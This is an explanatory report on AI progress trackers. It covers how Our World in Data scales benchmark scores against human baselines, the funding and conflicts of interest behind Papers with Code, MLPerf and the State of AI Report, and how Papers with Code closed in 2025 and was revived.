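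Leaving out government money matters most for China. In the 2026 AI Index, private AI investment in 2025 was 23 times as high in the United States as in China. But Chinese state investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion of private investment that Quid counted in China from 2013 to 2025. The two figures cover different periods and may overlap, but the state funding is clearly too large to leave out when comparing the two countries.

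The largest gap is capital spending, the money companies put into long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers. A technology company that builds a data center with its own profits makes no deal, so Quid does not count the spending. Air Street Press estimated capital spending on US data centers at about $350 billion in 2025, roughly as much as all private investment in AI companies worldwide. Benaich reports in the 2026 edition that four American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud computing networks, expect about $733 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than the AI Index's total for all deals in 2025.

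Adding investment in AI companies to the hyperscalers' capital spending would give a misleading total. The hyperscalers' figure includes some spending that has little to do with AI, and the same money can be counted twice. If investors put $10 billion into an AI lab, and the lab pays $6 billion of it to a cloud company that spends it on new data centres, the total would be $16 billion, although investors provided only $10 billion.

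## Turning other people's data into charts: Our World in Data

Our World in Data collects almost none of the numbers in its AI charts. Its investment totals, for example, come from Quid by way of the AI Index. The site selects the data, does some processing, adds an explanation and brings the data to a wider public.

### What a republisher adds

Our World in Data thinks entrepreneurs and engineers have too much control over decisions about AI, and wants more people to take part. Most of its AI charts show long time series that a non-specialist can understand at a glance. Sometimes it can choose between competing datasets. For private AI investment, it has listed two charts with the same title, one using data from CSET and the other from Quid, so anyone quoting an Our World in Data figure on this topic needs to name the data supplier.

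Processing data can be as simple as making country names consistent, but it sometimes takes judgement. In Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, Max Roser explains that his team debated how to adjust AI investment for inflation. No price index exists for the things AI companies buy, so the team used US consumer prices. The adjusted series shows what else the money could have bought, but not how much AI development it paid for, because the price of computing fell over the same years.

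A typical data page on the site also names the supplier, links to the processing code and offers a dated archive copy, which makes mistakes easier to find. Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that Google's language model PaLM took over 5 million times as much computation to train as AlexNet, an image classifier from ten years earlier. An endnote gives PaLM's figure as 2.7 billion petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is a million billion calculations) but then divides 2.5 billion by AlexNet's 470 petaFLOP. The correct ratio is 5.7 million, not 5.3 million, so the article's claim still holds.

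When other publishers reprint the charts, more people see them, but Our World in Data has less control over the wording. The World Economic Forum (2022) republished Roser's article in the month it came out, with a heading that described AI's language and image recognition abilities as "now comparable to those of humans". In the current heading on Roser's own page, these abilities "have developed very rapidly". The data were the same, but either the Forum strengthened the heading or Roser later softened it.

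The main AI charts come from a small number of suppliers:

| Chart | Supplier | Where the supplier's numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train AI systems | Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, later Epoch AI | Estimates for systems the researchers consider notable |
| Test scores relative to human performance | Douwe Kiela and colleagues | Published results |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | Papers with Code | Published results |
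| Corporate investment | AI Index | Quid's database |
| Scholarly publications | CSET | Its own count |
| Share of companies using AI | AI Index | A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey |

Our World in Data's *Share of companies using artificial intelligence technology* (2026) credits "McKinsey & Company Survey via AI Index". A reader who doubts a number in that chart has to go back through the AI Index to McKinsey's survey questions to check what counted as using AI.

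### From test scores to lines on a chart

The site's best-known AI chart compares AI test scores with human performance. It began as a figure in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a platform where people write questions that current AI models get wrong. The figure supported the paper's argument that fixed tests stop being useful too quickly. Two years later, Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, by Kiela and three colleagues, called the figure "hopelessly outdated" and added newer tests for language models. Our World in Data imported the new data on 2 April 2024.

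The site then named an ability for each test. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) lists twelve:

| Label on the chart | Test | What the test contains |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting recognition | MNIST | Handwritten digits |
| Speech recognition | Switchboard | Recorded conversations |
| Image recognition | ImageNet | Labelled photographs |
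| Reading comprehension | SQuAD 1.1 | Questions about a passage |
| Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions | SQuAD 2.0 | The same, but the passage does not answer every question |
| Language understanding | GLUE | Nine language tasks |
| Nuanced language interpretation | SuperGLUE | Ten harder language tasks |
| Predictive reasoning | HellaSwag | Predicting how a scene continues |
| General knowledge tests | MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects |
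| Complex reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard | Tasks on which earlier models did worse than people |
| Math problem-solving | GSM8K | School-level word problems |
| Code generation | HumanEval | Programming problems |

The labels make the chart readable, but most of them are much broader than the tests. "Handwriting recognition" covers only digits, and "math problem-solving" means school exercises. A line that passes human level shows that AI systems beat people on the test, but not necessarily on the rest of the ability named in the label.

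The last step puts all twelve tests on one scale:

scaled score = 100 × (score − human baseline) ÷ (human baseline − first score)

The first score is always −100 and the human baseline is 0. For the first score, Kiela and his colleagues used the best result in the paper that introduced the test. They say Papers with Code made later results much easier to find, so gaps in its leaderboards may have carried over to the chart.

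Suppose the first system scored 50 and the current one scores 95. With a human baseline of 90, the current system stands at

100 × (95 − 90) ÷ (90 − 50) = +12.5

With a human baseline of 94, it stands at

100 × (95 − 94) ÷ (94 − 50) = +2.3

With a baseline of 96, it would be at −2.2, still below human level. The AI system is the same in all three cases.

*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports a best GLUE score of 70.0 when the test came out and 83.9 in May 2019, against a human baseline of 87.1. On a scale where the initial best score is −100 and the human baseline is 0, the best system of May 2019 is at 100 × (83.9 − 87.1) ÷ (87.1 − 70.0) = −19, so AI had closed about four fifths of the initial gap in roughly a year.

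Contextual AI's published formula divides by the absolute value of the gap between the first score and the human baseline. For accuracies, the result is the same as long as the first system was worse than people. For error rates, where lower is better, the formula would give the first system a score of +100, so anyone using it has to convert errors to accuracies first.

Both of this scale's fixed points do not change, so a new record does not move the earlier records. This is an advantage over the relative improvement that Ott and colleagues calculated for Papers with Code.

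### Who the humans were

Everything above depends on the human baseline, which researchers measured differently for each test. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and had five people answer each of up to 500 test questions. The majority answer counted as the human answer. They reasonably call this baseline conservative. On one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, their workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. On another, the workers had seen 20 examples, while the models had trained on 364,000.

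*SuperGLUE* (2019) used a similar procedure for only some of the ten tasks, with up to 30 practice examples and average pay of $23.75 an hour. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced the human baselines for four other tasks to separate papers with their own methods. Workers on one of these tasks earned $3.60 an hour, which may have affected how carefully they read.

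The human baseline also depends heavily on whether it uses one person's answers or the majority answer. If five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. A system that scores 90 on a test where the first score was 50 would get +33 on the chart with a baseline of 80, but −9 with a baseline of 94. The chart mixes the two approaches. The SQuAD 1.1 baseline compares one worker's answer with the answers of others, while the SQuAD 2.0 baseline uses the majority answer. By 2023 the best systems beat the human baseline by 8.3 points on SQuAD 1.1 and by 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0, and some of that difference may come from how the baselines were calculated.

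The human score on BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task with yes-or-no questions, is noisy because people answered only 100 questions. They got 89% right, with a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 100), or about 3.1 points. One of the leading systems scored 92.4% on the full test, and its 3.4-point lead could easily be chance.

Some of the official answers are also wrong. One BoolQ question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is yes. An AI system that has learned the habits of the people who wrote the answers may therefore gain a point that a careful human reader loses.

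Newer guidance tries to fix these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how uncertain their score is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and sampling adults who represent the population and have at least an upper secondary education. That would make baselines comparable, but such adults are only one reasonable comparison group. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* estimates that on technical and scientific tests, AI passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. It warns that the human data are sparse, but the date when AI reached "human level" clearly varies by years depending on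 which people it is compared with.

### What crossing zero shows

A line above zero shows that an AI system scored higher on the test than the people in the baseline, not that it can replace them. In 2021, Kiela and colleagues wrote that models with "super-human" scores still failed on simple examples and struggled in real use. One of their examples is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models that scored over 90% on standard tests could not exceed 50% on later rounds of questions that people had written to fool them. This somewhat exaggerates the weakness, because questions were included only if a similar model had failed on them. The models are also long out of date, but the general warning still applies, and Roser gives it too in an endnote to his article.

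The height of a line above zero means even less, because the highest possible value differs between tests. If a test has a first score of 50 and a human baseline of 90, a perfect score of 100 is plotted at only +25. On GLUE, where the first score was 70.0 and the human baseline is 87.1, a perfect score would be plotted at +75. A value of +25 may therefore represent a perfect score on one test and a score with many mistakes on another.

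Our World in Data's chart *Performance of artificial intelligence systems on Atari games* uses a different scale from the test-score chart. It sets human performance at 100%, so a system at 100 matches people, whereas the same score on the test-score chart would be far above human performance.

### Why the steepness of the lines can mislead

The lines for newer tests climb much faster, and Contextual AI draws the same conclusion from its own version of the chart. Part of the effect comes from the scale, which starts every test at −100 no matter how good AI was when the test came out.

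Suppose the best score AI could get on a set of questions was 20 in 2010, 50 in 2016, 80 in 2020 and 90 in 2022, and that people score 90. If researchers had published the test in 2010, its line would have taken twelve years to reach zero, the human level. If they had published it in 2020, the line would have taken two years, even though AI progress was the same. A five-point gain on the test would also move the line by 12.5 points if the first score was 50, but by 50 points if it was 80.

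Roser makes the argument about starting dates in an endnote and warns against overstating the apparent acceleration. The testing method also changed. Contextual AI notes that newer models often had to answer after seeing few or no examples, which made their curves slightly less steep. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* goes further and argues that slopes and turning points are meaningless unless the scores have natural units, which most don't.

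Still, the acceleration is probably more than an artefact. When GLUE came out, its creators thought that solving it was beyond the methods of the time, but AI models saturated it within a year, and that evidence does not depend on the chart's scale. It is fair to conclude from the chart that AI passed these human baselines one after another and that newer tests lasted less long than their designers hoped, but comparing the slopes of two lines adds nothing reliable.

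### Reading an "updated" date

The data in the test-score chart end in 2023, but Our World in Data still had the page up in December 2026, with the next update planned for 3 January 2027. Its suggested citation includes the date the reader opens the page, so a report could cite "2026" for scores that are three years old. In the 2023 data, BIG-Bench Hard, a test of complex reasoning, was the only one of the newer tests on which AI still lagged noticeably. A reader in 2026 might mistake that result for evidence that complex reasoning was still a weak point of AI.

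The "updated" date on an Our World in Data chart can change when the scores have not. Three copies of the technical file behind *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) give the latest update as 10 April, 18 May and 17 August 2026. All three contain the same checksum for the data, a number calculated from the contents that would almost certainly change if any score did. Only the checksum for the accompanying description differs.

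The "last updated" date can also be too early. Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026) has a "last updated" date of 30 January 2026, although the site retrieved the data on 13 May. The safest date to use is that of the last point on the chart, and the next safest is the date on which the site fetched the data from its supplier. For the test-score chart, a good citation would be "Kiela and colleagues, data to 2023, via Our World in Data". The dataset's title is no help, because the page uses the title of the 2021 paper for data from the 2023 article.

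Keeping a chart current also depends on its supplier continuing to publish data. Our World in Data's *ImageNet* (2024) uses Papers with Code data from 23 July 2024, a year before that site closed, so the series cannot continue without a new source. Another chart showed the share of computer science PhDs specialising in AI. When its supplier stopped updating the data, Our World in Data replaced it in August 2024 with a chart of the total number of AI PhD graduates. The new chart is current but measures something different, since the total can rise while the share falls if other fields of computer science grow faster.

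### What the newer series changed

Much of the site's recent AI data comes from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles records of AI models and their test scores. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) plots Epoch AI's own test results on hard mathematics problems, some of which take specialists days. The scale runs from 0 to 100% of the problems, so it has a clear maximum and needs no human baseline, but without one the chart cannot show when AI passes people. According to the page, OpenAI paid for the test and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which matters when comparing its models with those of its rivals.

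Our World in Data has similarly changed how it charts MMLU. The test-score chart labels it "general knowledge tests", scales scores against human performance and ends in 2023. The newer chart shows plain percentages and continues into 2026, with the best result so far for each country or region. Some models were given example questions first and others weren't, so small gaps between countries may be due to this difference in testing.

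Our World in Data's *The length of software tasks AI systems can do on their own* comes closest to using a natural unit. It uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and measures tasks by how long they take human professionals. GPT-3.5, from 2022, could only do tasks that take people a few seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, could do 20-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. Doubling the minutes means doubling the task length anywhere on the scale, so slopes are more meaningful here than on the test-score chart, though the scale still depends on how long people take. The text calls 20 minutes the level of "today", but the chart stops in mid-2025 and later models have gone far beyond it.

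Our World in Data's chart *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* uses data from Microsoft, which sells generative AI products. The site copies the world figure from Microsoft's report and warns that readers cannot reproduce it by averaging the country figures, because Microsoft filled in some of them from regional estimates.

Frequent updates can change past values, a problem the old chart never had. Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), an automatic comparison of two versions of its data, covers 19 to 30 August 2026. In that time, Epoch AI's list of about 1,050 systems gained three models and lost one from DeepSeek, and one from Alibaba moved from "language" to "multiple domains". Two of the new models had come out in June, so the data for the most recent months had been incomplete. One of them, LongCat-2.0, raised the number of large-scale AI systems from China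 in 2026 from 9 to 10.

The long-run trend barely changed between the two versions. In both, training computation grew 4.3-fold a year between 2010 and 2026, doubling every 5.7 months (12 ÷ log₂ 4.3), which is close to the six months Roser reported in 2022. Counts for the current year are much less stable, so anyone who quotes one should also save the site's dated archive copy.

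## Who paid for the trackers, and what happened to them

Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025 after running it for five and a half years, which made saved copies of the site more valuable. The other three trackers were still publishing in late 2026, each with a different source of funding. All the funders had interests that gave them a motive to bias the records. Showing actual bias would require comparing the records with other evidence, which hardly anyone has done for these four trackers.

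### Facebook and Papers with Code

Facebook bought Atlas ML, the small British company behind Papers with Code, in December 2019. MergerLinks (2019), a database of company takeovers, lists the terms as undisclosed. International Business Times attributes the $40 million figure that circulated later to unnamed sources, so it is best treated as an estimate. The sale went almost unnoticed until the news site TechCrunch wrote about it in February 2020.

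*Why Did Facebook Acquire Another AI Startup (Atlas ML)?*, by the analyst Modjeska, suggests that Facebook wanted faster testing of its own models, a pool of engineers to recruit from and control over access to AI code. The last reason is doubtful, because Papers with Code mostly linked to code hosted elsewhere, often on GitHub, which Microsoft owned. The faster testing would have come from sotabench, Atlas ML's other product, which ran submitted programs on benchmarks instead of copying scores from papers. Sotabench could have caught many wrong entries on the leaderboards. Its code, on Papers with Code's GitHub page, last changed in May 2023 and March 2024.

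The purchase also gave Facebook some influence over how researchers publish. In April 2020, according to Meta AI, the large machine learning conference NeurIPS made a checklist from the Papers with Code team part of its code submission process. The share of accepted NeurIPS papers that came with code had already risen from 50% in 2018 to about 75% in 2019, before the purchase.

The founders sold the site with a public promise, quoted in CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), that it would "remain a neutral, open and free resource". A more practical safeguard was that people from any company could enter or correct results, and anyone could download the whole collection and look for bias. CodeSOTA, a rival tracker with little reason to favour Meta, writes that the promise held until the closure, but it doesn't describe any check. Meta had a motive to bias the site, but that alone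 doesn't show that the site was biased. One possible check would be to repeat the comparison that Koch and colleagues made for conference papers, separately for Meta and its main competitors, before and after December 2019. If the site's share of Meta's papers had risen much faster than its share of Google's, that would be evidence of bias.

Papers with Code grew under Facebook. It had about 1,500 leaderboards when Facebook bought it, according to a guide to the site's closure by Coursera, an online course company. Singh and colleagues counted 11,470 in June 2023.

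### Members who enter their own contest

MLCommons has a more obvious conflict of interest. In June 2026 the consortium said that more than 125 members and affiliates supported it. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies help choose the tests, enter them, judge one another's entries and advertise the results.

It is hard to tell whether the choice of tests reflects NVIDIA's influence or good judgement. Training version 6.0 added DeepSeek-V3, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Five months later, NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin system made its largest gain on this test. But MLCommons gives a reason for adding the test that would hold whoever sat in the working group, which is that all the major new generative models of the previous two years had used this kind of sparse computation. A suite without such a test would have been out of date, and NVIDIA designs its chips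 for the models its customers run, so an unbiased choice would probably have led to the same result.

MLPerf's main safeguards are review by competitors and the advisory board's approval of new tests. They work well against companies that break the rules, but they do nothing about selective entry, which the rules allow and which is the only distortion in MLPerf supported by solid evidence.

### An investor who reviews his own field

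Air Street Capital, Benaich's venture capital firm, publishes the State of AI Report and gives it away free. The firm presumably gains from the attention, since founders looking for money are likely to know the report. The report's website calls it independent and contrasts it with vendor-sponsored reports. That is fair in that no company pays to appear, but Benaich has a financial stake in some of the companies he writes about.

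Benaich has become more open about his conflicts of interest. A review of the 2025 edition, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, mentions that he acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them. In his essay introducing the 2026 edition, he names Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey as investments of his in robotics and related models, and Profluent in biology. He introduces the list with "companies like", so it may be incomplete.

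The robotics part of the essay describes results from three companies, Skild, Wayve and Odyssey, and Benaich has invested in two of them. So few examples prove little about the full slide deck, but they are evidence that the selection is tilted toward his investments, which is more than anyone has shown for Papers with Code. The tilt could be innocent, since an investor puts money into companies whose work he finds important and then knows that work best. It also doesn't make the results wrong, and Benaich notes that Odyssey's figures come from the company's own experiments.

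Benaich's position may also make him more optimistic in general. He reports that companies built around AI are growing about three times as fast as companies that add AI to older software. He says the comparison doesn't show that AI causes the growth, but he suspects it does. Anyone who invests in such companies would like this to be true. The peer reviewers could object, but Benaich picks them and decides what to do with their comments. A better safeguard would be to mark every slide that features a company in which his firm holds shares. Readers could then count how often those companies appear in each edition compared with rivals that have similar results.

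### Grants, donations and the suppliers behind a chart

Our World in Data belongs to a British charity, the Global Change Data Lab, and is funded by grants from foundations and donations from readers. It does not sell AI products or invest in the companies on its charts. Foundations can still influence which topics the site covers through the work they fund. Max Roser's view that more people should have a say in AI is also a reason for the site to cover it, but neither influence would change the numbers on its charts.

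Some of Our World in Data's figures on AI use come from companies with a commercial interest in it, such as Microsoft and McKinsey, which sell related products or advice. Our World in Data's main safeguard is to name the supplier under the chart, but this only helps readers who look there, and reposted images often leave the name out.

### How Papers with Code ended

Papers with Code's GitHub page shows signs of neglect well before the closure. In August 2025 it displayed ten of the team's repositories, nine of them last changed between November 2022 and September 2024. It listed no public members, so outsiders could not tell who was responsible. The leaderboards may still have been up to date, since users entered many of the scores themselves.

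The clearest warning was a post on r/MachineLearning, online by 25 June 2025, titled *Paperswithcode has been compromised*. In it, a user describes looking for papers on CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs, and finding spam in place of the text. The user saved copies of eight damaged dataset pages. The spammers may not have needed to break in, because the site let people edit its pages. This open editing had filled the leaderboards, but it needed supervision, and apparently nobody was providing that any more.

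CodeSOTA dates the closure to 24 and 25 July. Visitors saw server errors and garbled text, and nobody answered the questions they left on GitHub. On 25 July Julien Chaumond, a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Hugging Face, announced a partnership with Meta to build a replacement, according to Coursera. Many users seem to have missed the announcement. A day later, cqsyf reported in *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub* that the site's address now led to GitHub, that the team had published no notice, and that it was unclear whether this was a fault or a permanent closure. Soon afterwards the address led to Hugging Face's Trending Papers, which listed popular papers with links to their code but had no score tables.

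People kept writing to the old Papers with Code team. Ecosyste.ms' *paperswithcode/paperswithcode issues and pull requests* lists ten messages, with titles such as "Bring back the website". In one, a user asked the team to mark the project as closed if it had shut down. Two were spam. About seven months after the earliest message, all ten were still open.

The most direct account from inside came almost a year later, when a user called jeffreysmith commented under Rogge's announcement of the revival. He wrote that he had handled the purchase for Facebook and then managed the team, and that the company had abandoned the original mission and let the site "rot". He gave no dates or reasons, and a username doesn't prove identity, but his account is consistent with the old code, the spam and the unanswered messages. In 2019 Facebook had made promises about neutrality, openness and price, but did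 not commit to maintaining the site.

### What survived and what did not

Papers with Code had offered its full data for download under an open licence, but the files were on the site's own servers. The GitHub page for the data, as Ecosyste.ms recorded it in April 2025, was only about three kilobytes and held a short description and links to those files. The links had no dates in them, so each new export would have replaced the one before. If Meta had switched off the servers before anyone made a copy, the data would have been lost despite the open licence.

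Copies did survive. Coursera reports that the GitHub data was last updated on 8 September 2025. There is also a copy on Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, where Christopher Akiki and Niels Rogge appear as members, and a note from Hugging Face gives the end of July as the date of the files. The archive has five parts:

| Part | Rows |
|---|---|
| Papers with abstracts | 576,000 |
| Links between papers and code | 300,000 |
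| Datasets | 15,000 |
| Methods | 8,730 |
| Evaluation tables | 2,250 |

The evaluation tables seem few compared with the thousands of leaderboards, but each row probably covers a whole task with several datasets, since Singh and colleagues found 1,660 tasks in 2023.

Other counts of the site's contents also disagree. CodeSOTA gives a peak of 9,327 benchmarks, fewer than the 11,470 leaderboards that Singh and colleagues had downloaded two years earlier. It also gives 79,817 as the number of papers in one place and as the number of links to code in another, while the archive has 300,000 links. In *SOTAVerified the open verification layer for ML research*, uberdavid, a machine learning researcher at Meta who independently built a successor, counts 59,000 benchmark results in the data he inherited, compared with 70,559 in June 2023. Different counting rules could explain much of this, or some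 results may have been lost when people converted the files. Counting the rows of a saved copy and giving its date would be a safer way to report the site's size.

The archive also preserves the mistakes that were on the site in July 2025, such as scores on the wrong leaderboard, because nobody can correct them any more. The spam dates from June and the files from July, so the dataset descriptions may contain some of it. Comparing them with the copy that Ott and colleagues took in July 2022 would be one way to check.

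The closure also broke things that depended on the live site, such as the API and Our World in Data's ImageNet chart. Links in old papers to particular leaderboards now lead to a general list of popular papers.

The open licence let others build on the old data without asking Meta. Wizwand used it for its first version. Its second, in February 2026, uses a language model to decide which results are comparable, since different names for one dataset had caused trouble in the original. SOTAVerified lets people report that they have rerun a result. CodeSOTA has the strictest stated rule, listing a score only if its code runs. It makes an exception for models that companies offer only over the internet, for which it accepts a dated source and a description of the test. The exception is sensible, but it means these entries are reported scores, much like those on the old site.

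### The revival and its one checker

In May 2026, Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, launched a new Papers with Code at a slightly different address. In June the old address still led to Trending Papers, and one user inferred from this that Hugging Face had bought the original site.

Rogge started with a small set of prominent papers, so the earlier history remains in the archives. The new site fixes some weaknesses of the old one. Leaderboards can now show several metrics, such as error rate and speed for speech recognition. Users can submit work that is not on arXiv, including blog posts and code. For tests of coding agents, the site also reports the scaffold around the model.

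AI agents build the leaderboards, but having Rogge as the only checker creates a bottleneck. Suppose it takes a minute to compare a result with its paper. Checking as many results as the old site had in June 2023 would take

70,559 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,176 hours

or about 29 weeks of full-time work. If machine learning papers on arXiv still produced only the 115,000 results a year that the 2019 figures suggest, checking them all would take one person a full year, every year. Sampling would be far cheaper. If Rogge checked 300 randomly chosen results and found no mistakes, he could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the results were wrong (3 ÷ 300). This would take about five hours. It would say nothing about missing results, and it only works if the sample is random, because an agent may be reliable on well-known papers and careless on others.

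The new site also depends on a single company, Hugging Face, which sells computing services and benefits when researchers visit its pages. *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (Rogge, 2026), an August article about the site's search function, showcases three of the company's products. Niels Rogge wrote in May that he was adding scores gradually, beginning with models supported by the Transformers library, which Hugging Face makes. This gives open models that run on the company's software a head start in the new record, though he may have begun with the papers he knew best. The early leaderboards are therefore a poor basis for comparing open models with closed ones.

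jeffreysmith thought that Hugging Face was probably where the site had always belonged and called the company a better than average steward of such resources. That may be true. Facebook also had a good reputation for open research when it bought the original, and Stojnic praised it for exactly this at the time.

### Why the other three lasted

MLPerf continues because its members need it. Companies that sell AI servers want published results to show customers, and they have to enter new rounds because old results go out of date. Training version 6.0 had four first-time entrants and more than twice as many cloud systems as the round before. No single member could close the project the way Meta closed Papers with Code. Losing the interest of the big chip makers would still weaken it, since most entrants depend on NVIDIA's chips.

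The State of AI Report continues because Benaich wants to write it. He calls it a labour of love, and published the ninth edition in 2026. The report continued after Hogarth left in 2023, but would be unlikely to continue in the same form if Benaich left. The damage would be limited, because the old editions are finished documents under a Creative Commons licence and would remain readable, and outsiders could take over grading the open forecasts.

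Our World in Data has a staff and covers many topics besides AI, so its AI charts do not need separate funding. Charitable funding alone is not enough to keep a tracker going. The Electronic Frontier Foundation is also a nonprofit funded largely by donations, and its AI measurement project lasted less than a year. This may be because the work was a side project for the foundation, while collecting and publishing data is Our World in Data's main work. Papers with Code could also be called a side project for Meta, whose business did not depend on it.

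With so few cases, this is only a plausible pattern, but it suggests asking who would soon have a problem if a tracker stopped. If MLPerf stopped, several large companies with products to sell would. The closure of Papers with Code affected thousands of researchers, none of whom had paid for it or had any say in closing it.

### Steps for starting or relying on a tracker

Someone who starts a tracker should publish a complete export on a fixed schedule, with the date in the file name, and keep at least one copy somewhere the tracker's owner does not control. A backup held by the company that runs the site could disappear along with it. Old exports should stay available so that researchers can see what the tracker contained in a given month. The files for a table of scores are small, so storing them costs almost nothing.

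A tracker's licence should allow copying and reuse from the first day, because changing it later can require the agreement of everyone who has contributed. Papers with Code used a share-alike licence, which requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to release it on the same terms. This keeps successors open but may deter companies that want to mix the data with their own. The State of AI Report's licence requires only credit. A site like Our World in Data can license only what it owns, so readers who want to reuse a supplier's figures also have to check the supplier's terms.

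At least two named people should be responsible for the record, with a public way to reach them. One name is better than the empty member list on the old GitHub page, but the tracker could be neglected if that person changed jobs or had a long illness. A site that anyone can edit also needs someone to remove spam, and if nobody is doing that, it is better to close editing.

A tracker should have a plan for closure from its first version, while nobody has a reason to avoid the subject. The plan can be short, covering some months of notice, a final data export, and pages that stay readable after editing stops. Stanford's DAWNBench did roughly this, and its page still shows its results with the date of each record. If a company buys the tracker, the sale agreement should include the same terms and let the founders or another body take back the name and web address if the buyer stops maintaining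 the site.

People who rely on a tracker should save the rows they use, with the date, and note the original paper or log behind every figure that matters. Before citing a site, they can check when a maintainer last answered a question, which is better evidence of upkeep than an "updated" date that a program may have set. They should also find out who funds the tracker, and whether the funder or its investments appear in the figure they want to quote. If so, it is worth looking for the same number from another source.
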